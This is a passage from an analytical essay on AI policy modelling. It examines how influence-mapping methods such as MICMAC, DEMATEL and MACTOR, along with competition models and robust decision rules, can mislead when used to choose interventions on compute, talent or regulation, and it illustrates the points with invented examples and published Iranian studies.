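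For a government considering limits on computing power, this means the number of competitors is the first thing to consider. Dziuda suggests that the answer may be to restrict the number of companies and then support those that remain. However, extra resources bring AGI sooner, even where they make it safer when it arrives, so a government that wanted more time for outside safety research or writing laws could still reasonably prefer the limits.

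Models that derive influence from incentives still depend on their assumptions. Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached a nearly opposite conclusion about competition a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, each player chooses how few restrictions to put on a risky technology. Fewer restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest, but catastrophe follows if the most reckless player crosses an unknown threshold. The model finds that a single developer is safest, two competitors are the most reckless, and adding more competitors reduces the recklessness.

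The reason lies in how much a player gains from taking slightly more risk. In equilibrium, the following quantity can't exceed the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when recklessness rises by 1%:

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1+\pi/N}\cdot\alpha$$

Here *N* is the number of players, π is the value of winning to the player who values it most, on a scale where the loss from a catastrophe is 1, and α measures how decisive a technological advantage is. With π = 0.5 and α = 1, the quantity is 0.100 for two players, 0.073 for five and 0.043 for ten. It falls because a small extra risk is less likely to decide who wins when there are more rivals. By this formula, two is the worst number of players only if π is below 1, which means that even the player who values winning most would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

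Both models have clear logic, but they differ on whether a third competitor makes the race safer. In the 2025 model, imposing restrictions uses no resources, and every player has a product to compete with. In the 2026 model, safety uses up resources, and the reward goes to whoever arrives first. An official can at least ask which model's assumptions fit the industry better, which is not possible with a bare score of 3.

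### Policies that hold up across many models

When models disagree this much, a government could use simulation to look for policies that do reasonably well in all of them. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), published by the research organisation RAND, distinguishes this exploratory use of models from the more familiar use, prediction. An exploratory modeller runs many computational experiments with different assumptions to help people reason about a system that nobody understands well enough to predict.

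The approach suits deep uncertainty, in which analysts can't agree on probabilities for the competing models, scenarios or settings. According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews models of climate and the economy, the most common response is sensitivity analysis. Analysts can also look for a robust policy, one that depends as little as possible on any assumption being correct.

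One way to choose such a policy is to compare regret, the difference between a policy's result and the best result possible in the same future. The analyst finds each policy's largest regret across all the futures and chooses the policy for which it is smallest, which requires no probabilities. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies this rule to climate policy across many possible model structures and finds that it favours faster cuts in emissions.

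Two invented policies illustrate this in the capacity and limiter equations. Faster response raises *b* by half, and slower development is meant to cut *a* by 20%. The table gives the rise in capacity after five units of time, with *a* = 0.5 and a starting gap of 1. A smaller rise is better.

| Future | Rise with faster response | Rise with slower development | Regret, faster response | Regret, slower development |
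|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive politics (*b* = 0.75) | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Unresponsive politics (*b* = 0.2) | 4.30 | 3.44 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Responsive politics, but restrictions backfire and raise *a* by 20% | 0.76 | 2.11 | 0 | 1.35 |

If the analyst considers only the first two futures, slower development is the better choice because its largest regret is 0.18, against 0.86 for the alternative. Adding the third future raises the largest regret from slower development to 1.35, which reverses the choice.

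A more cautious rule, max-min, selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. It still favours slower development, whose worst result is 3.44 against 4.30. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes max-min as often too conservative and concludes that no method gives policymakers a unique robust answer.

After choosing a policy, the analyst can search for the combinations of settings in which it does worse than the alternatives. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes this search as a crucial step in robust decision-making. In the example, the search would show that slower development fails when restrictions backfire. A government that chose slower development could then watch for black markets in chips and new foreign chip factories, and prepare to change course.

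AI policy has made little use of these methods. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) says the European Union developed its AI Act through consultation, impact assessment and legal analysis, without simulating how companies might adapt. Companies might, for example, restructure to avoid the "high-risk" category or move development elsewhere. The paper argues that simulation can answer such questions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues more modestly that simulation is useful for revealing unintended consequences, not for prediction. This claim is easier to defend while two models with a shared author give conflicting results about the effect of a third competitor.

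*Validation of exploratory modeling*, another RAND publication, argues that researchers who use exploratory modelling must validate their research strategy instead of a single model. This means justifying which models they included, how they sampled from them, and how they drew conclusions from the results. For AI, the choice of models is likely to be the hardest to justify. An analyst who left out the backfire future would have recommended the opposite policy, much as a panel that forgets a factor gets a different ranking.

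Even two models can be informative if they make different assumptions. Merging ten AI companies into two would lower the risk in the 2026 race model but increase recklessness in Polborn's earlier one. Merging them into a single developer looks safer in both, although neither comparison includes the danger of giving one organisation so much power.

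## From a high score to a leverage point

Many studies recommend interventions directly from a map. *Applying a systems thinking approach*, a study of foodborne disease monitoring in African countries, treated the variables central to the main feedback loops as potential intervention points. The essay *Stop Using Leverage Points* describes how researchers at a development agency applied the term "leverage points" to variables with a high degree of influence on the whole map. To plan projects, they then took those variables out of the map and redrew them as straight chains from cause to result, which removed the feedback just when it was needed.

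The inference "this factor scores high on influence, so intervene there" needs six premises:

1. The list contains the factors that matter, sensibly divided.
2. The scores track real causes.
3. Adding and multiplying the scores gives a meaningful result.
4. The links stay the same when someone intervenes.
5. Someone can move the factor at an acceptable cost.
6. Moving it helps.

Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and treats them as independent, can be only about 53% sure that all six hold.

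The first two concern the panel's list of factors and the scores it gives them. A factor missing from the list gets no score, and splitting a factor in two changes the scores of everything linked to it. The scores are based on experts' beliefs, and an expert who has watched compute and capability rise together for years has never seen what happens when only one of them changes. A panel could choose its factors well and judge every cause correctly and still go wrong on the other four.

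### Recoding the grades

The grades 1, 2 and 3 form an ordinal scale, which fixes their order but not the size of the gaps. The numbers 1, 3 and 9 keep the same order, and engineers often use them in similar matrices when they plan products. Here is the six-factor example under both codings.

| Factor | Direct, 1-2-3 | Direct, 1-3-9 | Three steps, 1-2-3 | Three steps, 1-3-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
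| Capability | 6 | 13 | 113 | 684 |
| Compute | 5 | 11 | 108 | 798 |
| Competitive pressure | 5 | 7 | 102 | 561 |
| Talent | 5 | 12 | 80 | 402 |
| Regulation | 4 | 5 | 83 | 456 |
| Alignment progress | 2 | 2 | 42 | 122 |

With direct scores, talent ranks second alone instead of tying with two other factors. The mean becomes 8.33, so competitive pressure moves from relay to dependent and regulation from dependent to autonomous.

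When strong links are coded as 9 instead of 3, compute overtakes capability at three steps in MICMAC. Compute also ranks above capability in DEMATEL, at 2.64 to 2.37. Both methods had used the same coding, so their earlier agreement that capability came first made that result look safer than it was. Compute has a strong link to capability, which has a strong link to competitive pressure. Multiplying along that chain gives 3 × 3 = 9 under the old coding and 9 × 9 = 81 under the new one.

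Some codings also reverse the direct ranking. If weak, average and strong links are coded as 4, 5 and 6, regulation scores 5 + 4 + 4 = 13 and ranks above talent, which scores 6 + 5 = 11. This happens whenever two weak links add up to more than one strong link, and the labels "weak, average, strong" don't rule that out.

A panel can check which of its direct rankings depend only on the order of the grades by sorting each row from strongest to weakest and comparing the rows position by position. Capability has 3, 2, 1, and no other factor beats it in any position, so it comes first under every coding that keeps the order and leaves empty cells at 0. Alignment progress, with 1, 1, 0, always comes last. Talent, with 3, 2, 0, can rank anywhere from second to fifth. The check takes a few minutes, but it doesn't extend to multiplied scores, where even first place depends on the coding.

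### Observing and intervening

The number of storks and the number of human births are strongly correlated. *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference* (Dablander and Hinne, 2019) uses this textbook case to explain the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between prediction and intervention. If economic development raises both numbers, counting storks can help predict births, but releasing more storks will not increase births.

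Pearl writes the first kind of question as $P(Y \mid X = x)$, the probability of *Y* given that we observe that *X* is *x*. He writes the second as $P(Y \mid do(X = x))$, the probability of *Y* if somebody sets *X* to *x*. Setting a factor removes every arrow into it, since its usual causes no longer determine its value.

Cutting those arrows changes the ranking in the six-factor example. The last column below gives each factor's three-step influence with that factor held fixed, so no chain can pass back through it.

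| Factor | Three steps, ordinary | Three steps, factor held in place |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | 80 | 74 |
| Capability | 113 | 69 |
| Compute | 108 | 62 |
| Competitive pressure | 102 | 54 |
| Regulation | 83 | 51 |
| Alignment progress | 42 | 34 |

Talent rises from fifth to first in the held scores because nearly half of the ordinary scores for compute and competitive pressure came from chains of influence that loop back to them, while very little of talent's score did. The held scores suit a lasting control, such as a fixed cap on chips. The ordinary scores are a better fit for a one-off push, because the feedback still operates afterward. A planner therefore has to choose the kind of policy before reading the ranking.

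Dablander and Hinne also tested whether a factor's position in a network reveals its causal effect. They generated random networks of 10 to 50 factors with known one-way causes, produced 5,000 observations from each, and estimated a network of associations from those data. They then scored the factors on five measures of centrality. For four of the measures, the most central factor was mostly no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the largest causal effect.

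The exception was eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to links with important factors. This is somewhat reassuring for MICMAC users, because MICMAC at a high power does much the same. It also helps that a panel specifies the direction of each link, which the estimated networks lacked. But AI maps contain feedback loops and both positive and negative effects. The simulated causes had no feedback loops, and the advantage of eigenvector centrality became much less clear when positive and negative effects were equally likely.

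### People respond to policy

A map with correct arrows can still mislead if people change their behaviour in response to a policy. The economist Robert Lucas made this argument about forecasting models in 1976. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government accepts more inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and companies come to expect higher inflation and adjust wages and prices, and the pattern shifts. Similarly, if a government announces that it will limit AI chip purchases from next year, companies have a reason to buy early, so the rule could increase compute before reducing it.

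Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, made the related point in 1975 that in monetary policy a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. Suppose a panel measures alignment progress by scores on a safety test, and a regulator then makes those scores a condition of release. Developers will train their models to pass. The measured factor will rise, but its earlier links to the other factors may no longer hold.

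Some links may still be reliable despite both arguments. Training large models requires chips for technical reasons, so the link from compute to capability should survive a new policy better than the link from competitive pressure to compute, which depends on decisions by people who can react to the policy. Even the technical link can weaken, since a limit on chips gives developers a reason to learn to do more with fewer. A panel could at least mark which scores depend mainly on engineering and which on people's choices, and treat the second group as provisional.

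Some policies change the links on purpose. *Navigating simplicity and complexity of social-ecological systems* (2024) studied a model of a poverty trap. Where permanent poverty was the only outcome, people could escape only if the structure of the feedbacks or the strength of individual ones changed, and a better starting position could not free them.

In the six-factor example, the arrow from capability to competitive pressure carries 219 of the 528 points of three-step influence, or 41%. An agreement under which rivals lose less by waiting would weaken that arrow directly. It might be the best option available, but influence scores would not identify it because they rank factors rather than the arrows between them.

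### Who can move the factor?

Godet's school knew that influence alone wasn't enough, and built a companion method for studying the people involved. In MACTOR (Matrix of Alliances and Conflicts: Tactics, Objectives and Recommendations), analysts start with the key factors from a MICMAC study and look for the actors who control them.

Arcade and colleagues set out six stages. The analyst writes down each actor's aims, constraints and means of action, then identifies the issues the actors are likely to fight over. Next, the analyst records who supports or opposes each objective and scores how much each actor cares about it, from −4 to +4. The analyst then scores each actor's power over every other from 0 to 4 and recommends alliances. Finally, the analyst turns possible changes in the balance of power into questions for scenarios.

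An actor can also put pressure on another through a third. MACTOR adds this indirect power as follows, where $m_{ij}$ is the direct power of actor *i* over actor *j*:

$$M_{ij} = m_{ij} + \sum_k \min(m_{ik},\, m_{kj})$$

The chain is as strong as the weaker of its two links. Critics of MICMAC had wanted that method to use the same rule instead of multiplication.

Arcade and colleagues illustrate the method with a simplified, six-actor version of a 1978 study of air transport around Paris, which looked ahead to 1990. The state had the most direct power. Local residents' associations rose to second place once the analysts counted indirect power, because they could influence the state. The final power coefficients, which average 1, ran from 1.38 for the state to 0.45 for the charter airlines. The analysts advised the Paris airport authority to rely on the scheduled airlines, which had more influence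 over the state, even though the authority shared more interests with the charter airlines.

By 1990 the European charter companies were in serious trouble, and Arcade and colleagues present this as a success for the analysis. It is a weak test because they had redrawn the table of actors' strategies from memory and wrote the account knowing what had happened. They also admit that a different scale for the importance of objectives might have changed the results more noticeably, so MACTOR has the same problem as MICMAC with doing arithmetic on grades.

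Its benefit for AI is easy to see in an invented case. Suppose a government wants to slow the growth of compute.

| Actor | Position | Power | Position × power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | +2 | 1.3 | +2.6 |
| AI companies | −3 | 1.3 | −3.9 |
| Chip makers | −2 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Safety organisations | +4 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| Total | +1 | | −1.7 |

The supporters have a slight lead if we count how strongly people feel, but the opponents win once we count power. Compute's influence score is 5 in either case.

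A strong driver may also be beyond anyone's control. Almost nothing else on the list affects talent, but policies outside the list, such as visas or funding for doctoral places, might be effective. It is also possible that no policy would be, because the worldwide number of skilled researchers depends on millions of separate decisions about study and work, and a country that attracts researchers from abroad does not change the world total.

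An influence score also leaves out the cost of changing a factor. *Controlling complex policy problems* (Schoenenberger and Tanase, 2017) uses the structure of a network to look for leverage points in simulations. Schoenenberger and Tanase concede that their method doesn't show how a variable would have to be changed, or by how much, and that the necessary change may be too large to carry out. An influence score has the same limits. If a given budget can raise talent by 1% or alignment research funding by 20%, a higher score for talent doesn't show which is the better use of the money.

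### The right lever, pushed the wrong way

The sixth premise fails when people find the right leverage point and push it the wrong way, as Forrester warned. In his housing example, building homes without a matching effort to create jobs raised unemployment and welfare costs. Forrester also identified economic growth as a leverage point for the world's problems. Most governments would agree and try to speed growth up, but Meadows, who worked on the Club of Rome's study, concluded that the system sometimes needed slower growth, or none.

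Both examples come from simulations, so the public may have been right and the models wrong. But they show that people can agree on a leverage point and still disagree about which way to push it.

In the six-factor example, compute and talent both have a direct influence of 5. Suppose the goal is for alignment progress to keep up with capability. Talent adds 3 to alignment progress and 2 to capability, so more talent helps by 1 point. Compute adds 1 to alignment progress and 3 to capability, so more compute hurts by 2. A minister who read only the influence scores might subsidise both. Adding signs to the map helps but doesn't fully solve the problem, because the signed map of the same factors gave opposite answers about regulation and alignment depending on chain length and the choice of curve.

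Whether an intervention helps also depends on the goal, and the actors may not share one. *A Tale of Two Conceptual Tools* (2025) reports a criticism by Chan and colleagues that the leverage-point framework fits poorly where groups have competing and changing purposes. AI is such a case. A company that wants to lead the market and a regulator that wants more time for safety work could accept the same map, agree that compute is the leverage point, and still try to change it in opposite directions.

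### Meadows's twelve places to intervene

In 1999 Meadows published a list of the kinds of places where people can intervene in a system, and it has become the standard reference on leverage points. *Drivers of sustainability transformations* (Linnér and Wibeck, 2021) reproduces the list in her order, from least to most powerful. The AI examples below are illustrative and do not come from Meadows.

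| Rank | Place to intervene | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Parameters, such as taxes and standards | The amount of compute at which a licence becomes compulsory |
| 11 | Size of buffers relative to flows | A reserve of chips for safety research |
| 10 | Structure of material stocks and flows | Where chip factories and data centres are built |
| 9 | Length of delays | The time between an incident and a new rule |
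| 8 | Strength of balancing feedback | How firmly regulators respond to rising capability |
| 7 | Gain around reinforcing feedback | How much each advance adds to the next training budget |
| 6 | Information flows | Who sees incident reports and test results |
| 5 | Rules, incentives and punishments | Liability for harm caused by a model |
| 4 | Power to change the system's structure | Who can set up a new regulator or treaty body |
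| 3 | Goals | Whether developers aim above all to be first |
| 2 | The paradigm behind the goals | The belief that a race is unavoidable |
| 1 | Power to transcend paradigms | Willingness to treat any such belief as one view among several |

Most factor lists name quantities. Compute and talent are stocks, and Meadows ranked changes to the size of stocks near the bottom of her list. Competitive pressure is closer to rank 7. None of the six factors covers information flows or goals, so no scoring of them could identify either as a candidate. Incident response, which the AI Safety Camp team singled out in its simulation, involves delays (rank 9) and information (rank 6).

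Meadows's list ranks ways of intervening, and several of them can apply to one factor. To intervene on compute, a government could change a tax on chips (rank 12), require companies to report large training runs (rank 6), or make them liable for what the resulting models do (rank 5). It could not choose among these from compute's influence score alone, even if the score were perfect.

### Is her order right?

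The evidence for the order is thin. *Places to intervene in a model* notes that sustainability researchers have widely adopted the list, but it remains largely absent from the system modelling literature, where one might expect people to test it. Product on Purpose's *Systems map / Leverage points* says that the ranking rests on Meadows's experience and intuition, as she acknowledged. The only direct attempt at validation it identifies is Vodonick's 2014 study of three cohousing communities, which was small and qualitative and included no controlled comparison of interventions at different ranks.

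Schoenenberger and Tanase provide evidence against the low rank of parameters. They analysed World2, Forrester's model of the world economy and its resources, as a network of 64 variables and 93 links. For each variable they calculated control centrality, the share of the model that someone could in principle steer by acting on that variable alone. Seven variables tied for the top score of 0.44, and five of them were parameters.

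They then raised four of the seven highest-scoring variables by 10%, one at a time, and did the same with the four lowest. The high-scoring variables all had a clear effect, while the low-scoring ones had no effect on population or any of the model's other stocks. A 10% rise in the normal rate of capital investment changed the pattern of population growth from a peak followed by decline to a series of shrinking swings.

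The comparison was an easy test, however. The lowest score, 0.02, means that the variable could steer only itself out of 64, and the other three low-scoring variables did little better. The experiment left out the 53 variables in between, with scores from 0.38 to 0.42, which would have been a harder test. Schoenenberger and Tanase judged the effects by looking at the curves, and call for a systematic study across several models.

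Other work on world models also suggests that parameter values can matter a great deal. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) reports that an examination of the Club of Rome's model found it so sensitive to some parameters that its builders must have tuned them to get the published results. This sensitivity could mean that parameters have large effects in the real world, or just that the model was fragile.

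Escape in the poverty-trap model required a change in the feedbacks, which seems to support Meadows. But a modeller changes the strength of a feedback by changing a parameter. Meadows allowed for this when she wrote that parameters become leverage points if they trigger something higher on her list. The investment rate in World2 fits this exception, because it sets the gain around a loop in which capital produces more capital. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the ranking harder to refute, because a defender can reclassify any parameter that turns out to be powerful.

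A high rank doesn't make an intervention available either. *How do local authority plans to tackle obesity reflect systems thinking?* used Meadows's list to analyse local plans but left out the top-ranked point, transcending paradigms, as an unlikely point of intervention for local government. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* explains that deeper points are harder to move because the change is less tangible, meets more resistance from established interests and often needs many actors to coordinate. *Reconnecting with nature for sustainability* says that shallow points are less effective but still crucial. A minister with one year left in office could achieve more with a modest change to a reporting threshold than with a campaign to persuade companies that they aren't in a race.

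Linnér and Wibeck question whether choosing the right point of intervention is enough. They studied policy documents, media reports and focus groups with 136 people in five countries to learn what people think drives large social change. In these sources, no single driver was sufficient, and context and timing mattered as well as the point of intervention. A crisis can briefly make possible changes that were out of reach a month earlier. Because the study covers beliefs about change, it can't establish which drivers work, but the point about timing is a fair objection to any fixed ranking. They also caution against the word "lever", which suggests that one push leads to one result.

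### Maps as shortlists

Defenders of influence maps can reply that they meant the ranking only as a shortlist and a prompt for debate. Schoenenberger and Tanase, for example, offer their scores as a first screen to narrow down the variables that a modeller then tests. This is a reasonable use. *Towards a collaborative interdisciplinary systems approach to urban food system transformation* reports that there is no standard, widely accepted qualitative method for identifying leverage points, so a rough screen may be better than none.

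A screen still has to keep the good candidates, and its mistakes are hard to notice because nobody studies the factors it rejects. It therefore needs a sound list of factors and sound scores almost as much as a final ranking does, though it can tolerate more error in the arithmetic. In every version of the six-factor ranking in this section's two score tables, capability and compute stay in the top three, allowing for ties, and the remaining place goes to either talent or competitive pressure.

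Regulation never ranks above fourth in those tables, yet it is the only one of the six factors that a government sets by its own decision. A shortlist of the top three would give a minister three concerns and leave out the means of acting on them. The panel would avoid this by starting with the available actions, such as licences, visas, research grants and treaties. It could then use the map to trace what each action might do, including where it might backfire, and ask who would resist it.

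Using a map to prompt debate requires even less, since a wrong score can start a useful argument. But that use doesn't justify publishing the ranking as a finding. A group that values the map for the debate it prompts would do better to publish the cells its members disagreed about, with the reasons on each side.

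## How the choice of factors shapes the result

The six-factor example can show how a map changes when a panel splits or drops one factor and everything else stays the same. Published studies differ in too many other ways to isolate this effect.

### One factor becomes two

Suppose the panel decides that "regulation" is too broad and splits it into "domestic law" and "international agreement". It gives each new factor all of regulation's old scores and puts no link between the two. The brackets below show influence, then dependence.

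| Factor | One regulation factor | Two factors, scores copied | Two factors, scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Driver (5, 4) | Dependent (5, 6) | Relay (5, 4) |
| Talent | Driver (5, 1) | Autonomous (5, 1) | Driver (5, 1) |
| Regulation, or each of its parts | Dependent (4, 5) | Autonomous (4, 5) | Autonomous (2, 2.5) |
| Alignment progress | Dependent (2, 6) | Dependent (3, 7) | Dependent (2, 6) |
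| Competitive pressure | Relay (5, 5) | Relay (7, 6) | Relay (5, 5) |
| Capability | Relay (6, 6) | Relay (8, 6) | Relay (6, 6) |
| Mean | 4.5 | 5.14 | 3.86 |

When regulation is split into two kinds with copied scores, its effect on compute counts twice, so compute's dependence rises from 4 to 6. Capability, competitive pressure and alignment progress gain influence because they now act on both kinds. This lifts the mean to 36/7 = 5.14, above compute's influence of 5, so compute changes from a driver to a dependent factor. Talent becomes autonomous although neither of its scores has changed, and the map has no drivers left.

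Compute becomes a relay even if the panel halves the scores when it splits the factor. Compute keeps its scores of 5 and 4, but the same 27 points are now spread over seven factors instead of six. The mean therefore falls from 4.5 to 3.86, which puts Compute's dependence score of 4 above it.

Halving is also hard in practice. Half of 1 isn't on the scale, and an expert asked how strongly domestic law affects compute will probably answer 2 without checking how many related factors the list contains.

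Splitting regulation into two factors also changes indirect scores, and no single correction preserves both these and the direct scores. The chain from competitive pressure through regulation to compute was originally worth 2 × 2 = 4. If the panel copies regulation's scores to both new factors, there are two such chains, worth 8 together. If it halves the scores, each chain is worth 1 × 1, or 2 together. Multiplying regulation's links by 0.5 keeps direct scores the same, but keeping two-step chains the same requires multiplying them by about 0.71. At three steps in MICMAC, capability ranks first and compute third if the panel copies the scores, and the two swap places if it halves them.

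Splitting a factor can still be useful, because a broad factor can hide a driver. Domestic law and international agreement are different, since a minister can pass a law but can only negotiate an agreement. Suppose the panel also decides that an international agreement would affect competitive pressure with a strength of 3, while domestic law stays at 1. International agreement then scores (6, 5) against a mean of 5.43 and becomes the only driver on the map.

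A panel can separate the two effects by first running the analysis with the original factor's scores copied to both new factors, then changing the cells it disagrees with. Here, international agreement rises because of a new belief, and compute falls because of the arithmetic. If the panel can't name a cell in which the two new factors differ, it has no reason to split the original.

### Factors left off the list

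Leaving out a factor can distort the result more than splitting one. Omitting competitive pressure lowers capability's influence score from 6 to 3 and leaves its dependence score at 6. Its influence is now below the mean of 3.4, so the most influential factor on the original map becomes a dependent one. An official would conclude that capability is merely a product of the other factors.

A careful panel could partly fix this by adding a direct link from capability to compute. If the panel scores that link 2, capability and compute both become relays. But a panel that never thought of competitive pressure may not think of this link either.

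Leaving a factor's causes off the list can also make it look like a driver. If the panel added "visas and research training" and scored its effect on talent as 3, talent's dependence would rise from 1 to 4, the same as compute's. A low dependence score may therefore mean that a factor has few causes, or that the panel didn't list them.

Many studies start with a long list of factors and have experts shorten it before anyone scores the links between factors. Khodabakhshian, Pourezzat and Mazari (2026), in *Scenario planning for futures of education system of Iran*, collected 35 factors that might shape Iranian education as AI improves. They asked 23 experts to rate each factor's importance from 1 to 5 and kept the 18 with the highest averages. This left 17 factors out of the matrix, including chatbots, the commercialisation of schools and links with industry.

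This kind of screening assumes that experts can recognise influential factors without considering the links between them. The published scores support that only modestly. Among the 18 surviving factors, the correlation between average importance and later influence is about 0.53, so importance accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in influence. Adaptive learning, in which software adjusts lessons to the student, tied for the lowest average importance of the 18, at 4.17, but tied for sixth in influence. With dividing lines at the mean, it would be one of only two drivers. Some of the 17 rejected factors might have done as well, but nobody scored their influence.

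The rule for screening factors also shapes the result. In *Futures Studies on Artificial Intelligence Development in Iran*, Mohebbi and Torfi (2025) began with 25 factors and kept only those that experts rated above the midpoint for both importance and uncertainty. The 13 factors removed included legal and ethical frameworks, international sanctions, and cybersecurity with data transparency. This rule makes sense for writing scenarios, since there is little reason to explore alternatives to what everyone expects. It is a poor way to find influential factors, because it excludes any that are important but predictable.

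### Factors that overlap in meaning

Two factors overlap when they partly describe the same thing. Experts may then mistake the similarity for influence. If the panel in the example had rated domestic law and international agreement as affecting each other with a strength of 2, both would have scored (6, 7), above the mean of 5.71. Regulation, originally a dependent factor, would have become two relays. Some of that influence could be real, since treaties often lead to national laws. A panel can test for overlap by asking whether one factor could change while the other stayed the same. If nobody can describe such a case, the panel should merge the two factors.

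The education study has many candidates for merging among its 18 factors, including interactive learning, personalised learning, adaptive learning, cognitive learning and the psychology of learning. The experts scored 303 of the 306 possible links between different factors (99%) above zero. Mohebbi and Torfi's matrix is 92% full, excluding the empty diagonal. Both are far above the usual 20%. Two likely reasons are that factors overlap and that experts count indirect effects as direct.

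Overlap can also weaken the scenarios that analysts build from a map. Khodabakhshian and colleagues chose teacher–student collaboration and interactive learning as two independent axes, and wrote a scenario for each of the four combinations. But their experts had given each factor the maximum score of 3 for its effect on the other. If that is right, the two scenarios in which one factor is high and the other is low should be much less likely than the other two. The study still treats all four similarly.

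However, the top ranking in this study does not depend on any single overlap. Teacher–student collaboration has an influence score of 47 out of a possible 51, and the next factor has 43. Collaboration would still rank first if the panel removed any one of the other 17 factors.

In Mohebbi and Torfi's study, a rejected factor seems to have returned under another name. One of the study's two drivers is "challenges of technological singularity". A singularity usually means a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so fast that people can no longer predict or control the results. But in the study's scenarios, the examples of these challenges include missing ethical and security frameworks and privacy violations, which are close to the "legal and ethical frameworks" removed in the screening. A policymaker who read only the driver's name might prepare for AI that escapes human control, when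 the scenarios mostly call for ordinary data protection.

### Splitting the top factor in a real study

*Analysis of the Obstacles to Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Shoul, Amini and Arabpour, 2025) includes a full matrix, so anyone can repeat the splitting test on real scores. Fifteen experts rated the links among six obstacles from 0 to 4, and the researchers averaged the ratings before applying DEMATEL.

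| Obstacle | Direct influence | Direct dependence | Influence minus dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of transparency | 17.01 | 15.40 | +1.61 |
| Lack of legal regulations | 16.73 | 15.40 | +1.33 |
| Violation of data privacy | 15.60 | 16.33 | −0.73 |
| Lack of accountability | 15.58 | 15.54 | +0.04 |
| Violation of social justice and livelihood | 14.87 | 16.40 | −1.53 |
| Bias and discrimination | 14.14 | 14.86 | −0.72 |

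Shoul and colleagues define transparency as covering both whether people can understand a model and whether users can get information about it. Another team could reasonably have listed these separately. If both parts kept the original scores and had no link between them, each would still have an influence of 17.01, but four other obstacles would overtake them, led by lack of legal regulations at 20.66. If the team halved the scores instead, each part would have an influence of about 8.5, the lowest on the list.

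If the two parts were linked with a score of 4 in each direction, both would reach 21.01 and regain the lead. The study's main finding, that lack of transparency is the most influential obstacle, therefore depends on a decision about wording that its experts never had to make.

Splitting a lower factor also changes the result. The obstacle about social justice and livelihood covers job losses, inequality and autonomous weapons. *Ethical Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Use in Healthcare* (2025), which also uses DEMATEL, lists unemployment separately as one of ten risks. If Shoul and colleagues had given job losses a separate entry with the same scores as the original obstacle, bias would have risen from the lowest influence score to 18.14, above the new mean of 17.89. Bias rises this much because the experts gave its effect on social justice and livelihood the maximum score of 4.

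Transparency's original lead over legal regulation was small, at 0.28 points on direct influence. Each of the 15 experts gave five scores for the effects of missing regulation, and raising five of those 75 scores by one point each would put regulation ahead.

### Five studies, five lists

Shokri, Rezaeian and Keramati (2024–25), in *Futurology of Artificial Intelligence Governance in a Smart Government*, used MICMAC to study which variables drive the governance of AI, a question closer to AI policy. They took their criteria from academic journals, policy reports and government publications. The table compares their study with the three above and with *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development*, which sorted reasons for building AI ethically into management categories.

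| Study | Panel or source | Factors | Method | Top driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohebbi and Torfi | 12 experts: 3 academics and 9 from public and private organisations | 12, cut from 25 | MICMAC | Singularity challenges; technology observatories and accelerators |
| Shokri and colleagues | Review of research and policy documents | Governance criteria and sub-criteria | MICMAC | Transparency, data protection, ethics, risk management and sustainability |
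| Khodabakhshian and colleagues | 23 experts cut the list; 15 scored the links | 18, cut from 35; 4 chosen as key | MICMAC | Teacher–student collaboration |
| *Strategic Motivators for Ethical AI System Development* | 10 experts, recruited from an earlier survey | 8 categories covering 20 motivators | ISM | Human resources, then coordination |
| Shoul and colleagues | 15 experts, 11 of them academics | 6 | DEMATEL | Lack of transparency, then lack of legal regulations |

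"Top driver" doesn't mean quite the same thing in every row. Teacher–student collaboration has the highest influence score in the education study, but it is a relay rather than a driver because its dependence score is also the highest. The only factor that Khodabakhshian and colleagues class as a driver is global access to good education. They set it aside because they considered it hard for the school system to control, and chose four relays as key factors.

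The ISM study has a more serious inconsistency. Its abstract says that the categories "stakeholders" and "strategy and matrices" have strong driving power and weak dependence, but its table gives each of them a driving power of 2, the lowest of the eight, and a dependence of 8, the highest possible. A manager who followed the abstract would start with two categories that, according to the table, are driven by the others.

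### Could a reader have predicted the winners?

One way to judge what a matrix adds is to show an outsider only the research question and the list of factors, and ask which factor will rank first. If the outsider guesses correctly, the scoring has provided little new information, though the result may still be right, since some causes are obvious.

The result of the study of ethical obstacles would be fairly easy to guess from the names of the obstacles. Three are missing safeguards, with names that begin with "lack of", and the other three are harms (bias, privacy violations and injustice). People normally think of missing safeguards as causes of harm, and in the direct scores all three missing safeguards are net causes and all three harms are net effects. It is harder to predict which missing safeguard would come first, but five changed answers could reverse that part of the result.

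The ISM study examined what development organisations should consider, and grouped its 20 motivators under headings drawn from a guide to improving software processes. Because the headings included human resources, coordination and project administration, a management category was very likely to rank first. The headings are also a poor guide to their contents. Human resources covers appointing a leader for ethical AI and building diverse teams, while coordination includes "erosion of privacy", which few readers would expect. Regulatory compliance is one of the 20 motivators, but it can't rank first because it has no category of its own.

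Shokri and colleagues took their criteria from the AI governance literature, and the drivers they identified are familiar principles from it. *Futures Studies on AI Governance in Smart Governments* (2024), a related paper that shares an author, makes much the same recommendations, including regular revision of AI laws, better risk management and more secure systems. Its summary describes an analysis of policies and institutions, with no influence matrix. The overlap suggests the matrix did little to change the advice, although two papers with a common author aren't an independent test.

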